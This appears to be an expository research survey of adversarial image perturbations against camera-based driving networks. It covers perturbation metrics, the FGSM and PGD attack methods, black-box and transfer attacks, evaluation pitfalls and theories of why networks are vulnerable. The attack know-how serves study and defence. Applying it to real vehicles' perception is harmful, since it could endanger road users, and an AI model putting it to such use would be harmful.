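# Imperceptible image perturbations in driving perception: how their size relates to error, and what counts as undetectable

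## Driving cameras, perturbation size and how error is measured

A camera-based driving system feeds pictures of the road to neural networks, whose outputs help to decide how the car steers and brakes. An adversarial perturbation is a change to such a picture that someone has computed to make the output wrong. A digital picture records the strength of red, green and blue at every point as a whole number from 0 to 255, and shifting each of those numbers by one or two can be enough to change a network's output. The literature usually calls such changes imperceptible, but whether people can see them depends on their eyesight and the screen as well as on the size of the change.

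Imperceptible perturbations that cause errors were first discovered in image classification, not driving. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label they had chosen. They found a very small one every time they tried, and in one set of examples AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) replaced the slow search with a single calculation and attributed its success to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Both papers are now cited mainly as the starting points of this research. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, credits the 2013 work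 with the first observation and lists a decade of attacks, defences and competing explanations since.

### From the sensor to the steering command

nuScenes, a public dataset that the company nuTonomy (later Motional) recorded from cars in Boston and Singapore, supplies a concrete frame to follow. Each car carried six cameras. According to Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025), in *nuScenes Revisited*, each camera's sensor has 1600×1200 pixels, and the dataset drops the top 300 rows, which rarely matter for driving, to leave 1600×900.

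A pixel on the sensor measures how much light falls on it but not the light's colour, so manufacturers lay a mosaic of colour filters over the sensor. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the security of automotive camera pipelines, describes the most common mosaic, the Bayer pattern, in which every block of two by two pixels has one that records red, one blue and two green. Some automotive sensors replace some of the coloured filters with clear ones.

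An image signal processor then turns the raw readings into an ordinary colour picture. *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw sensor data, gives the usual order of steps. The processor subtracts the reading that the sensor produces in complete darkness, repairs defective pixels, and fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from its neighbours (demosaicing). It adjusts the white balance, multiplies each pixel's colour by a 3×3 matrix to reach a standard colour space, and compresses the range between the darkest and brightest parts of the scene (tone mapping). Finally, it rounds every value to one of 256 levels (8 bits) and compresses the file with a lossy format such as JPEG. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) adds a denoising step on the raw data. Manufacturers differ in the details, and Kühr and colleagues point out that the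 processor may also crop or rescale the picture to suit the network that will process it.

Images from the nuScenes cameras go through fewer processing steps. According to Scale AI, the company that labelled the dataset, the cameras output one byte per pixel in Bayer format, which software converts to full colour and compresses as JPEG. Demosaicing interpolates two thirds of the 4.32 million colour values in each frame from the 1.44 million that the sensor measured. Experiments on small perturbations change the finished colour values individually, and mostly ignore that, in general, no pattern of light on the sensor could have produced exactly the resulting picture. Kühr and colleagues make a related complaint that much of the field alters either the network's input or objects in the street, and skips the stages in between.

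How a driving system processes the finished picture depends on its design. Most real autonomous vehicles use a modular design, according to *Adversarial Driving* (Wu, Yunas and colleagues, 2021). Perception networks take the picture and produce boxes around vehicles and pedestrians, a class label for every pixel (road, pavement, car), or an estimate of distance. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame, so that the system treats a cyclist in successive pictures as the same cyclist. A prediction stage estimates where road users will be in a few seconds, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

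An end-to-end system replaces most or all of these stages with a single network. The NVIDIA network that Wu and colleagues attacked takes a 320×160-pixel image and returns one steering value, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Other networks also return an acceleration, or a path given as a series of future positions. Products can fall between the two designs. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, uses one network, Supercombo, both to find lane lines and the vehicle ahead and to plan the car's motion.

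In a modular system, losing an object's bounding box for one frame may do no harm, because the tracker can estimate the object's position until it is detected again. An end-to-end model outputs the steering value directly, so it has no such stage to correct an error. Wu and colleagues call end-to-end models particularly vulnerable, which is plausible, but they did not attack a modular system for comparison.

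### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write the picture as a list x of n colour values, each divided by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The perturbation δ is the altered picture minus the original, value by value. Its size has several measures:

- The L∞ size is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The L2 size is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
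- The root-mean-square change is the L2 size divided by √n, a kind of average change per value.
- The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change, in decibels (dB). It rises as the perturbation shrinks.

Experimenters usually set a maximum L∞ size in advance, called the budget and written ε (epsilon). The budget is easiest to read in levels out of 255, so ε = 2/255 means no colour value may change by more than two levels.

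Take the nuScenes frame. It has 1600 × 900 pixels with three colours each, so n = 4,320,000. If every value moves up or down by two levels, the L∞ size is 2/255, or about 0.0078, and the root-mean-square change is the same, since all the changes are equally large. The L2 size is 0.0078 × √4,320,000, about 16.3. The PSNR is 20 log₁₀(255/2), about 42 dB. (In practice the L2 size comes out a little smaller, because a value already at 255 has no room to rise, nor one at 0 to fall.)

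| Change to every value | L2 size at 1600×900 | L2 size at 320×160 | PSNR at either resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 8.2 | 1.5 | 48.1 dB |
| 2/255 | 16.3 | 3.1 | 42.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 32.6 | 6.1 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 65.2 | 12.3 | 30.1 dB |

The L2 size of a perturbation grows with the number of values in the image, even when each value changes by the same amount. Halving the width and height of the nuScenes frame also halves the L2 size of a two-level change, to about 8.2. An L2 limit of 16.3 allows a change of two levels per value on the full frame, but about 21 on the small picture that the NVIDIA network reads. An L2 figure is therefore useless without the resolution at which it was measured, which is often not the camera's resolution because most systems rescale the picture before the network reads it.

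The L2 size also does not show how a change is spread across the image. Turning a block of about 89 pixels (roughly nine by ten) from black to white also gives an L2 size of 16.3 and a PSNR of 42 dB on the full frame. Only the L∞ size differs between the two cases, at 1 instead of 0.0078.

The plain signal-to-noise ratio compares the perturbation δ with the brightness of the actual image x, while PSNR compares it with the maximum possible brightness. The plain ratio in decibels is 20 log₁₀(RMS(x) / RMS(δ)), where RMS is the root-mean-square value. For a two-level change, it is about 36 dB in a daylight frame with an RMS brightness of 0.5 and about 22 dB in a night frame at 0.1, while the PSNR is 42 dB in both.

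Published perturbation sizes need careful conversion because networks don't all use the same input scale. Szegedy and colleagues reported an average distortion of 0.0065 over 64 altered photographs, which is about 1.7 levels if their formula, a root-mean-square change on the 0-to-1 scale, applies there too. Goodfellow and colleagues give ε = 0.007 for their best-known example. They state that this equals one level, not the nearly two that multiplying by 255 would give, because the network rescales its input to a different range. They also used ε = 0.25, or 64 levels, on handwritten digits. That would be a large change to a street scene, but almost every pixel in the digit images is either ink or blank paper, and a person can still read the result.

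A more serious confusion appears in the driving literature, where Wu and colleagues state their limit as an L2 size of 0.03, which they equate with 8/255. On a 320×160 colour picture, an L2 size of 0.03 spread evenly would move each value by about a fiftieth of a level, and rounding to 8 bits would erase the change. Their attack adds or subtracts ε at every pixel, so the figure makes sense only as an L∞ size of eight levels. The corresponding L2 size is about 12.3, roughly 400 times the stated limit.

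### How an attack finds a perturbation

Training a neural network relies on a loss function J, a number that grows as the output departs from the right answer y. An attack holds the network's parameters θ fixed and looks for the change to the picture that makes the loss as large as possible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the problem in this form:

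maximise J(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ whose L∞ size is at most ε.

The solution is the worst-case perturbation for that budget. It can't be found by trying every candidate, because even if each colour value could only go up or down by ε, a nuScenes frame would have 2 to the power 4,320,000 of them. Attack algorithms approximate the solution, and most of them use the gradient ∇ₓJ, which lists, for each colour value, the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the whole gradient in a single pass back through the network.

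The gradient-sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, often abbreviated FGSM, takes one step and keeps only the signs:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Each colour value goes up by the full ε where the gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative. If the loss were linear in the colour values, no other perturbation within the budget could increase it more. In a deep network, the gradient is reliable only close to the original image, so a single full-sized step can increase the loss less than expected from the gradient.

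Projected gradient descent (PGD) answers this with many small steps and a fresh gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any value that is more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, back to the nearest allowed value. With a budget of two levels, a value that began at 120 must stay between 118 and 122, so a step to 123 ends at 122. If the budget is an L2 size, the projection instead scales down the whole perturbation by a single factor until it fits. The steps increase the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. Mądry and colleagues start the procedure from many random points inside the budget, because different starts can end at different perturbations.

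A steering angle is a continuous value, so an attack on it aims to shift the angle rather than cause a misclassification. In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) define the attack on such an output as maximising |m(x + δ) − m(x)|, the difference between the model's outputs for the altered and original images, and count it as a success when the difference exceeds a preset threshold. Wu and colleagues use the steering output itself as the loss, or its negative to push the car the other way. Their method does not require the correct steering angle, which an attacker would not have while the car is moving.

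The gradient-sign method and PGD are white-box attacks because they require the network's parameters. A black-box attacker has no access to parameters or gradients and typically submits images to the network and observes its outputs. Some authors call an attack grey-box if the attacker has part of the information. SimBA, a black-box method that Chen and colleagues describe, picks a random direction, such as a single pixel, makes a small change along it, and keeps the change if the network's confidence in the right answer falls. After T steps of length ε, the perturbation's L2 size is at most ε√T. Here ε is the length of one step, not a limit on the total size, so it is important to check a paper's definitions before comparing its numbers with others.

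An attacker without access to the target network can also compute the perturbation on another network and rely on it to carry over. How well this works varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on six small networks that classify handwritten digits, and perturbations made for one network caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another.

### Why an attack gives only a lower bound

Suppose PGD with a budget of 2/255 shifts a steering output by five degrees. Some perturbation within the budget then causes five degrees of error, but this result doesn't rule out another that causes ten. A small error under attack may therefore mean only that the search went badly, although a large one does prove that the model can fail.

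Mądry and colleagues offer the best case for trusting the search. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but concede that isolated perturbations with much higher loss could exist. Their images were handwritten digits and 32×32-pixel photographs, so the result may not hold for a camera frame with over a thousand times as many values.

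Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later re-examined more than 50 classifiers whose designers had reported how well they withstood attack. They combined four attacks and ran them in two versions. The version that needed more computation found lower accuracy than reported in all but one case, and the standard version found accuracy more than 10% lower than reported for 13 models. One cause they identified was that an extremely confident network can have a gradient so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD no gradient to follow. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient and lets the attack work, without changing any of the network's decisions. Another cause was a fixed step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD, halves the step when progress stalls and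 resumes from the most damaging perturbation found so far.

Driving experiments also show that a normally stronger attack can do less damage than a weaker one. When Chen and colleagues attacked a stop-sign detector, its score stayed at 95% under Auto-PGD but fell to 73% under the weaker one-step method. They suggest that Auto-PGD had little to exploit because the task had only one class of object. If both attacks had the same budget, however, the detector's worst-case score is at most 73%, and the 95% reflects Auto-PGD's failure to find a more damaging perturbation more than the detector's robustness.

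An error curve plots output error against perturbation size for one model, task and attack. The true worst-case error cannot fall as the allowed perturbation size grows, because every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. A measured curve can fall, however, when the attack algorithm misses a stronger perturbation that was available to it. This happened when Wu and colleagues built a single perturbation to apply to every frame of a drive. The average steering deviation it caused was slightly smaller at 4/255 than at 2/255.

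An error curve also needs a random-noise baseline, the error caused by unoptimised noise of the same size. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the model is sensitive to any disturbance or only to a carefully chosen one. Szegedy and colleagues made this comparison on two of their digit networks. Optimised changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 caused every image to be misclassified, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no misclassifications. Wu and colleagues match their noise to the attack more exactly by randomly adding or subtracting the same ε at each pixel, so that both have the same L∞ and L2 size. Gaussian noise, the more common choice, can match the attack only in root-mean-square size, because a few of its values are always far larger than average.

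### Measuring the error

The measures below cover the pipeline's outputs in order, from perception to the car's movement. A harmful perturbation lowers the scores marked "higher" and raises those marked "lower".

| Measure | Definition | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Mean intersection-over-union (mIoU) | For each class, the pixels that prediction and true label share, divided by the pixels that either one gives to the class; then the mean over classes | higher |
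| Average precision (AP) | For one class of object, the share of detections that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real objects found); mAP is the mean over classes | higher |
| Depth error | The average gap between predicted and true distance, in metres or as a fraction of the true distance | lower |
| Steering error | The average gap between the steering output and a reference, in degrees or in the model's own units | lower |
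| Path displacement | The average distance in metres between planned and reference positions at the same future moments | lower |
| Driving score | The share of a route that the car completes in simulation, multiplied by a penalty factor that shrinks with each collision or traffic offence | higher |

For average precision, a detection usually counts as correct when the intersection over union of its box and the true box reaches some minimum, which is 0.5 for "mAP@50". Planning papers often call path displacement "L2 error", meaning a distance on the road rather than the L2 size of a perturbation.

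Some of these definitions compare the model's output under attack with its output on the clean picture, rather than with the truth. Wu and colleagues do this for steering, since a car moving through a simulator has no human driver's record to compare with. Chen and colleagues do it for the distance to the vehicle ahead. This measures how far a perturbation moves the output, which is not quite the same as how wrong the output becomes. Chen and colleagues also report negative average errors, so overestimates and underestimates evidently cancel, and an average near zero could come from widely scattered errors.

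Perception scores are also an imperfect guide to harm on the road. Average precision counts a missed car in the lane ahead the same as one parked across the street. Fong and colleagues describe two measures in nuScenes that address this. One is a composite detection score that combines average precision with errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes, and it tracks planning performance more closely than average precision alone. The other compares the plan a planner makes from the detector's boxes with the one it makes from human-labelled boxes.

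Researchers usually measure path displacement and steering error in open-loop tests, which score predictions on recorded images, so the model's outputs don't affect the next frame. A driving score requires a closed-loop test, in which the outputs drive the vehicle, normally in a simulator. An error in one frame then changes the view in the next, and can grow or correct itself.

Fong and colleagues, who helped to create nuScenes, say plainly that open-loop scores are a weak measure of planning. One published planner that used only the car's own past and present motion outperformed planners with cameras and lidar on the dataset's customary open-loop test. Later work found that end-to-end planners on nuScenes also rely mainly on the car's own motion. Such a planner would show almost no path displacement under an image perturbation of any size, because the image hardly affects its output.

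## Why a very small change can move the output a long way

Changing one colour value by two levels barely affects a network's output. But a camera picture has hundreds of thousands or millions of colour values, and an attacker can choose the direction of every change so that all the tiny effects push the output the same way. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel, because about half push the output in each direction. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014.

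### The first-order estimate

Let f(x) be one output of the network, such as a steering value, and let g be its gradient with respect to the n colour values. For a small enough perturbation δ,

f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

This is a first-order estimate, which treats f as linear near x and ignores any change in the gradient along the way. Under an L∞ budget ε, the gradient-sign perturbation makes every term as large as possible, and the sum is then

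ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides each sign, as in the noise that Wu and colleagues used for comparison. The average change in f is zero. The variances of independent terms add, and each term contributes ε²gᵢ², so the typical change (the standard deviation) is

ε√(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) = ε‖g‖₂.

The worst case therefore exceeds random noise by a factor of ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, which doesn't depend on the budget. If the n entries of g look like draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Then ‖g‖₁ is about nσ√(2/π) and ‖g‖₂ is about σ√n, so the factor is about √(2n/π).

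| Input size | Colour values n | Factor if the gradient covers the whole picture | Factor if it covers a tenth of the values | Upper limit, √n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 44 | 14 | 55 |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 310 | 98 | 388 |
| 320×160 | 153,600 | 313 | 99 | 392 |
| 1600×900 | 4,320,000 | 1,660 | 520 | 2,080 |

In a hypothetical steering network with a 320×160 input, changing a single colour value by one level moves the steering angle by a hundred-thousandth of a degree on average. Changing every value by two levels then moves the angle by about 3 degrees in the worst case, and typically by about a hundredth of a degree if each value is randomly raised or lowered.

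The Gaussian assumption probably overstates the factor, because a steering output is likely to depend far more on lane markings and the edge of the road than on the sky, which concentrates most of the gradient in a few regions. If only a fraction s of the colour values matter, and the gradient is Gaussian among those, the factor is multiplied by √s. It shrinks further if a few entries are much larger than the rest, and falls to 1 if the output depends on a single value. It reaches its upper limit of √n only when every entry has the same absolute value. An experimenter with white-box access can calculate the exact factor for any picture from its gradient.

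An L2 budget removes this dependence on the gradient's shape. The attacker can change the sensitive values more, and the best perturbation is proportional to g. It changes the output by the L2 budget times ‖g‖₂, while random noise of the same L2 size typically changes it by 1/√n of that, so the factor is always √n. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule that, to first order, an attack with a budget of ε in the Lp norm raises the loss by ε‖g‖_q, where g is now the gradient of the loss and 1/p + 1/q = 1.

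### How the worst case grows with the number of pixels

The worst-case effect is a sum of n absolute values, so Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to grow in proportion to n. That holds only if the individual gradient entries stay the same size as the picture grows. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that they shrink, because of how engineers choose a network's starting weights.

Before training, the weights are random numbers, usually with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs their neuron receives. This keeps the signal from growing or shrinking too much from layer to layer. A neuron connected to all n colour values then has weights of about 1/√n, and their absolute values sum to about n/√n = √n. The worst-case effect of a fixed L∞ budget is proportional to this sum, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles the effect.

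Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same holds for deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. To find the gradient for one colour value, they multiply the weights along each path from that value to the output, then add the products for all paths on which every ReLU is on. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the cross-terms average to zero when this sum is squared. Each step along a path contributes a factor of 2/(number of inputs to that unit) from the weight's variance and ½ from the chance that the ReLU is on. In a fully connected network, multiplying by the number of paths cancels every layer's width except the input's. The expected square of each gradient entry is therefore 1/n, however many layers there are.

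It follows that ‖g‖₂ does not depend on the size of the picture, while ‖g‖₁ grows as √n. In an untrained network, random noise of a given L∞ size therefore has the same typical effect at any resolution, but the worst-case perturbation of that size has a larger effect at higher resolutions. Its effect would be about 5.3 times larger for a 1600×900 input than for a 320×160 one. The theorem also covers convolutional networks, apart from small effects at the picture's borders. It does not cover residual networks, a common design in which some connections skip layers, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principles to apply.

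Training makes the weights depend on one another, so the behaviour of trained networks has to be tested by experiment. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32×32 photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the pictures to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. For each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was the same at every size, but the average L1 norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √n, and PGD succeeded more often on the larger pictures. PGD could change each pixel by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, which is about a fifth of a level in an 8-bit picture, and such pictures can store only whole levels. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the trend, but its success rates don't apply to camera files.

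Regularisation weakened this trend. Here, it means either adding a penalty on the gradient's size to the training loss or training on perturbed pictures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the two are equivalent to first order. As they strengthened the regularisation, the growth with √n became less steep and eventually stopped. Accuracy hardly changed at first, but it began to fall at about the point where the dependence on picture size disappeared.

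### Does resolution cause the effect, or training?

Enlarging a picture by copying pixels adds no information, and it need not make a classifier any easier to attack. Suppose a network classifies 32×32 pictures, and each picture is enlarged to 256×256 so that every pixel becomes an 8×8 block. A classifier for the large pictures can average each block back to a single pixel and then apply the small network. It is exactly as robust as the small network, because the average of 64 changes, each no larger than ε, is also no larger than ε. The extra vulnerability that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found at 256×256 therefore came from the solution that ordinary training reached, since a solution without it was available. They say that with strong regularisation, the network acted as if it had first shrunk the pictures to their original size.

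The averaging classifier also shows that the ratio of worst case to random noise can rise without the attack getting stronger. Averaging 64 random signs makes the noise eight times weaker but leaves the worst case unchanged, so the ratio rises eightfold. Much the same happens when a driving system averages a 1600×900 frame down to a smaller network input. The factor of 1,660 may still hold for the full frame, but part of it then comes from the rescaling, which suppresses noise, and only the rest from the network's sensitivity.

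Real high-resolution photographs contain extra detail, so a fair test has to start with them and shrink them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues did this with about 80,000 photographs of 256×256 pixels in 12 classes, and vulnerability rose with image size much as before. However, networks trained on perturbed images balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones, apparently because they made good use of the extra detail.

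Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a larger version of this test. They shrank three sets of images (vegetable seeds, dishes of food and AI-generated pictures) to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on a single resolution. They used four architectures, each with ordinary training and with three defences. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per colour value that was enough to make it misclassify 90% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. This change fell as resolution rose, with or without defences. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the gap narrowed at higher resolutions.

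The mean squared changes were typically between one millionth and one ten-thousandth, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This is a root-mean-square change of a quarter of a level to two and a half levels in an 8-bit image. At the lower end, rounding to 8 bits would erase most of a perturbation spread evenly over the picture, but an attacker could reach the same average by changing one value in fifteen by a full level.

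This design controls the content of the pictures better than any comparison between datasets, but it doesn't fully isolate resolution. The convolutional networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The fourth architecture, built on OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, resizes every picture to 224×224, so a higher resolution changes what the attacker can alter but not the network's input size. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the cause could lie in the geometry of high-dimensional data or in the architecture of the networks. The averaging argument and the regularisation results suggest that the cause lies in the networks, at least for artificially enlarged pictures.

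Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, as training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on new ones, and that this gap widened with √n. They suggest that, away from the training images, a network's gradients tend to return towards what they were before training. The last few points of accuracy came with a large increase in the gradients. A driving network constantly processes new scenes, so its gradients on training footage could understate how far a small change can move its output on the road.

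### Altering only part of the picture

The first-order account predicts how much larger the perturbation must be when an attacker can change only some of the colour values. In a linear model, each value contributes a share of ‖g‖₁. If the attacker controls k of the n values, chosen at random, their expected share is k/n, so success should depend only on the product ε·k/n. An attacker limited to a tenth of the values would need ten times the per-value budget, such as 20 levels instead of two. Under an L2 budget, success should depend on ε√(k/n), so the same attacker would need only about 3.2 times the budget.

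Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested this prediction on three classifiers, the largest of them a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each picture, they randomly chose k of its n colour values, let PGD change only those, and recorded how often it succeeded at each budget. Plotting success rate against budget gave a different curve for each fraction k/n, but the curves nearly coincided once they multiplied the budget by k/n (or by √(k/n) for L2). The success rate dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

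The match is impressive because a formula for the simplest possible linear classifier predicted the behaviour of a deep network. It also helps distinguish between two families of explanation. Godfrey and colleagues compare their formula with one from a geometric theory, which implies that attack success should not depend on k for either kind of budget. They stop short of calling this a contradiction, because the theory relies on a series of inequalities and was meant to show that adversarial examples exist, not how often attacks succeed.

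However, random subsets don't show how unevenly the gradient is spread. A randomly chosen tenth of the input holds, on average, a tenth of the gradient, whether the sensitivity is spread across the picture or concentrated in one corner. An attacker who picked the most sensitive tenth would do better, and much better if a few regions hold most of the gradient. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that most attacks confined to part of the input choose that part more carefully than theirs did.

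The linear formula works only if the gradient at the original picture stays roughly valid across the whole perturbation. Godfrey and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri that ReLU networks with several layers and random weights are linear over large regions of their input space. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and if those pieces are large compared with the perturbation, the perturbed picture rarely leaves the piece on which the gradient was computed. Like the √n theorem, the proof applies to networks before training.

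### Explanations from geometry

Other researchers place the cause in high-dimensional space itself. When a class of images spreads smoothly over a space with many dimensions, most of its members lie very near the edge of any region that a classifier could assign to it. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate, makes this precise. Let γ be the mean squared change per colour value and U the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the space of possible pictures. If the classifier gives the class less than half of that space, the probability that it either misclassifies a picture or can be fooled within that size is at least

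1 − U·e^(−πnγ) / (2π√(nγ)).

If U stays bounded while n grows, the exponential goes to zero and the probability approaches 1 for any fixed γ. This holds for any classifier, so better training could not help.

Real images don't satisfy the condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies by drawing a box around at least 30,000 varied copies of its pictures. The volume was e^(−λn), and λ rose with resolution. For the vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. A class confined to so small a volume must be extremely dense there, so U grows at least as fast as e^(λn). With γ at one ten-thousandth, πγ is about 0.0003, far too small to offset λ, so the formula gives a minimum probability below zero, which is uninformative. The theorem therefore can't be used to call adversarial examples inevitable in photographs. This doesn't prove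 that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to lie far enough apart, and nobody has a practical way to check that for natural images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the geometry of the network's classes instead of the data. For each class, they take every possible picture that the network assigns to it with over 90% confidence and measure how many directions this set varies in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, equals the full number of dimensions if the set varies equally in all of them, and 1 if it varies in only one. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for actual photographs of a class. Nearly all the pictures that the network confidently classifies as cats look like noise to a person. Salvatore et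 al. reason that if the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, every picture must be close to it.

They tested this on 18 networks whose accuracy under attack at 8/255 ranged from 0% to about 71%. The more robust networks had lower-dimensional regions that lay farther from a random noise image. Even in the most robust networks, the regions had about 250 dimensions. In the few classes whose regions had the fewest dimensions, images sampled from the region started to look like real animals.

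The correlation is clear, but it isn't evidence about cause. None of the networks had been trained to have lower-dimensional regions, so robustness may reduce the dimension rather than the other way round. High dimension and vulnerability could even be nearly the same property, since a region that is close to every picture almost has to extend in every direction.

Their theoretical model shows the direction of the effect, but its distances are also much larger than the perturbations it is meant to explain. The model treats the region as an ellipsoid, and the squared distance from a random point to it falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. A perturbation of eight levels on a 32×32 picture has a squared L2 size of only about 3.

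### Non-robust features and superposition

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that perturbations are often meaningful to the task, whereas the explanations so far treat them as meaningless. As *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) summarizes their claim, networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the right answer on ordinary pictures but do not survive small perturbations. For example, a faint texture might appear in most photographs of one class and few of another. A network that learns to use the texture becomes more accurate, but an attacker can add or erase it without anyone noticing.

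Their best-known experiment, listed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025), tests this directly. The experimenters perturb pictures of dogs, for example, until a network classifies them as cats, then label them "cat". To a person, every label is wrong. Yet a new network trained on these pictures classifies ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly, so the perturbations must contain something that is true of real cats. This is hard to explain if adversarial perturbations are merely flaws of one network. It is compatible with the first-order account, which describes how small effects add up but does not explain why the gradient points where it does.

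A newer explanation starts from how networks store what they have learned. Inside a network, a feature such as "has wheels" corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the numbers that the layer outputs). A layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if the directions are not all at right angles, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. The cost is interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with each direction of length 1, then reading off feature j gives

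aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ).

On ordinary pictures, few features are active at once, so their combined contribution to the error is small. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, choosing each one's sign so that it adds to the error. These negligible contributions then add up, as they do with the pixels.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could calculate the best attack from the arrangement of the features. The perturbations found by projected gradient descent (PGD) matched the prediction with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, it learned features at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted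 attacks failed.

They also found a reason attacks transfer between networks. When correlations in the training data made separately trained networks arrange their features the same way, 98% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangement differed from network to network, and only 5% transferred. A similar effect may explain the wide range of transfer rates that Szegedy and colleagues reported for their digit networks.

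The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-10 and forced the last layer before the output through a bottleneck. They tested how well interference between classes predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. The correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions for ten classes, but accuracy on clean pictures was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Without a bottleneck, strong weight decay, a standard form of regularisation, made the network use fewer dimensions and raised the correlation to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, and the result with ten dimensions suggests that interference at the output is a minor factor in an ordinary ten-class network.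 A steering network with a single output has no competing classes to interfere there, so superposition would have to act in earlier layers, where the evidence is preliminary.

Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause. They varied it in toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition made the networks easier to attack, except in one case where features sat in opposite pairs, and training on perturbed inputs reduced superposition. In real networks they could test only whether such training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features at a time, on versions of the classifier ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. Reconstruction was better for the more robust versions, as expected if they had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis say they have no other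 explanation, but robust training changes a network in many ways, and any change that made the activations simpler would also make them easier to reconstruct.

Elimadi tries to join the two ideas by arguing that training on perturbed inputs makes a network stop using its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together. In his toy data, 30 features were strong and 70 were 30 times weaker, and the networks trained on perturbed inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The set-up made this result close to inevitable, because no network could have relied on the weak features under attack. The attack was a tenth the size of the average input, which is at least about five times the value of a weak feature.

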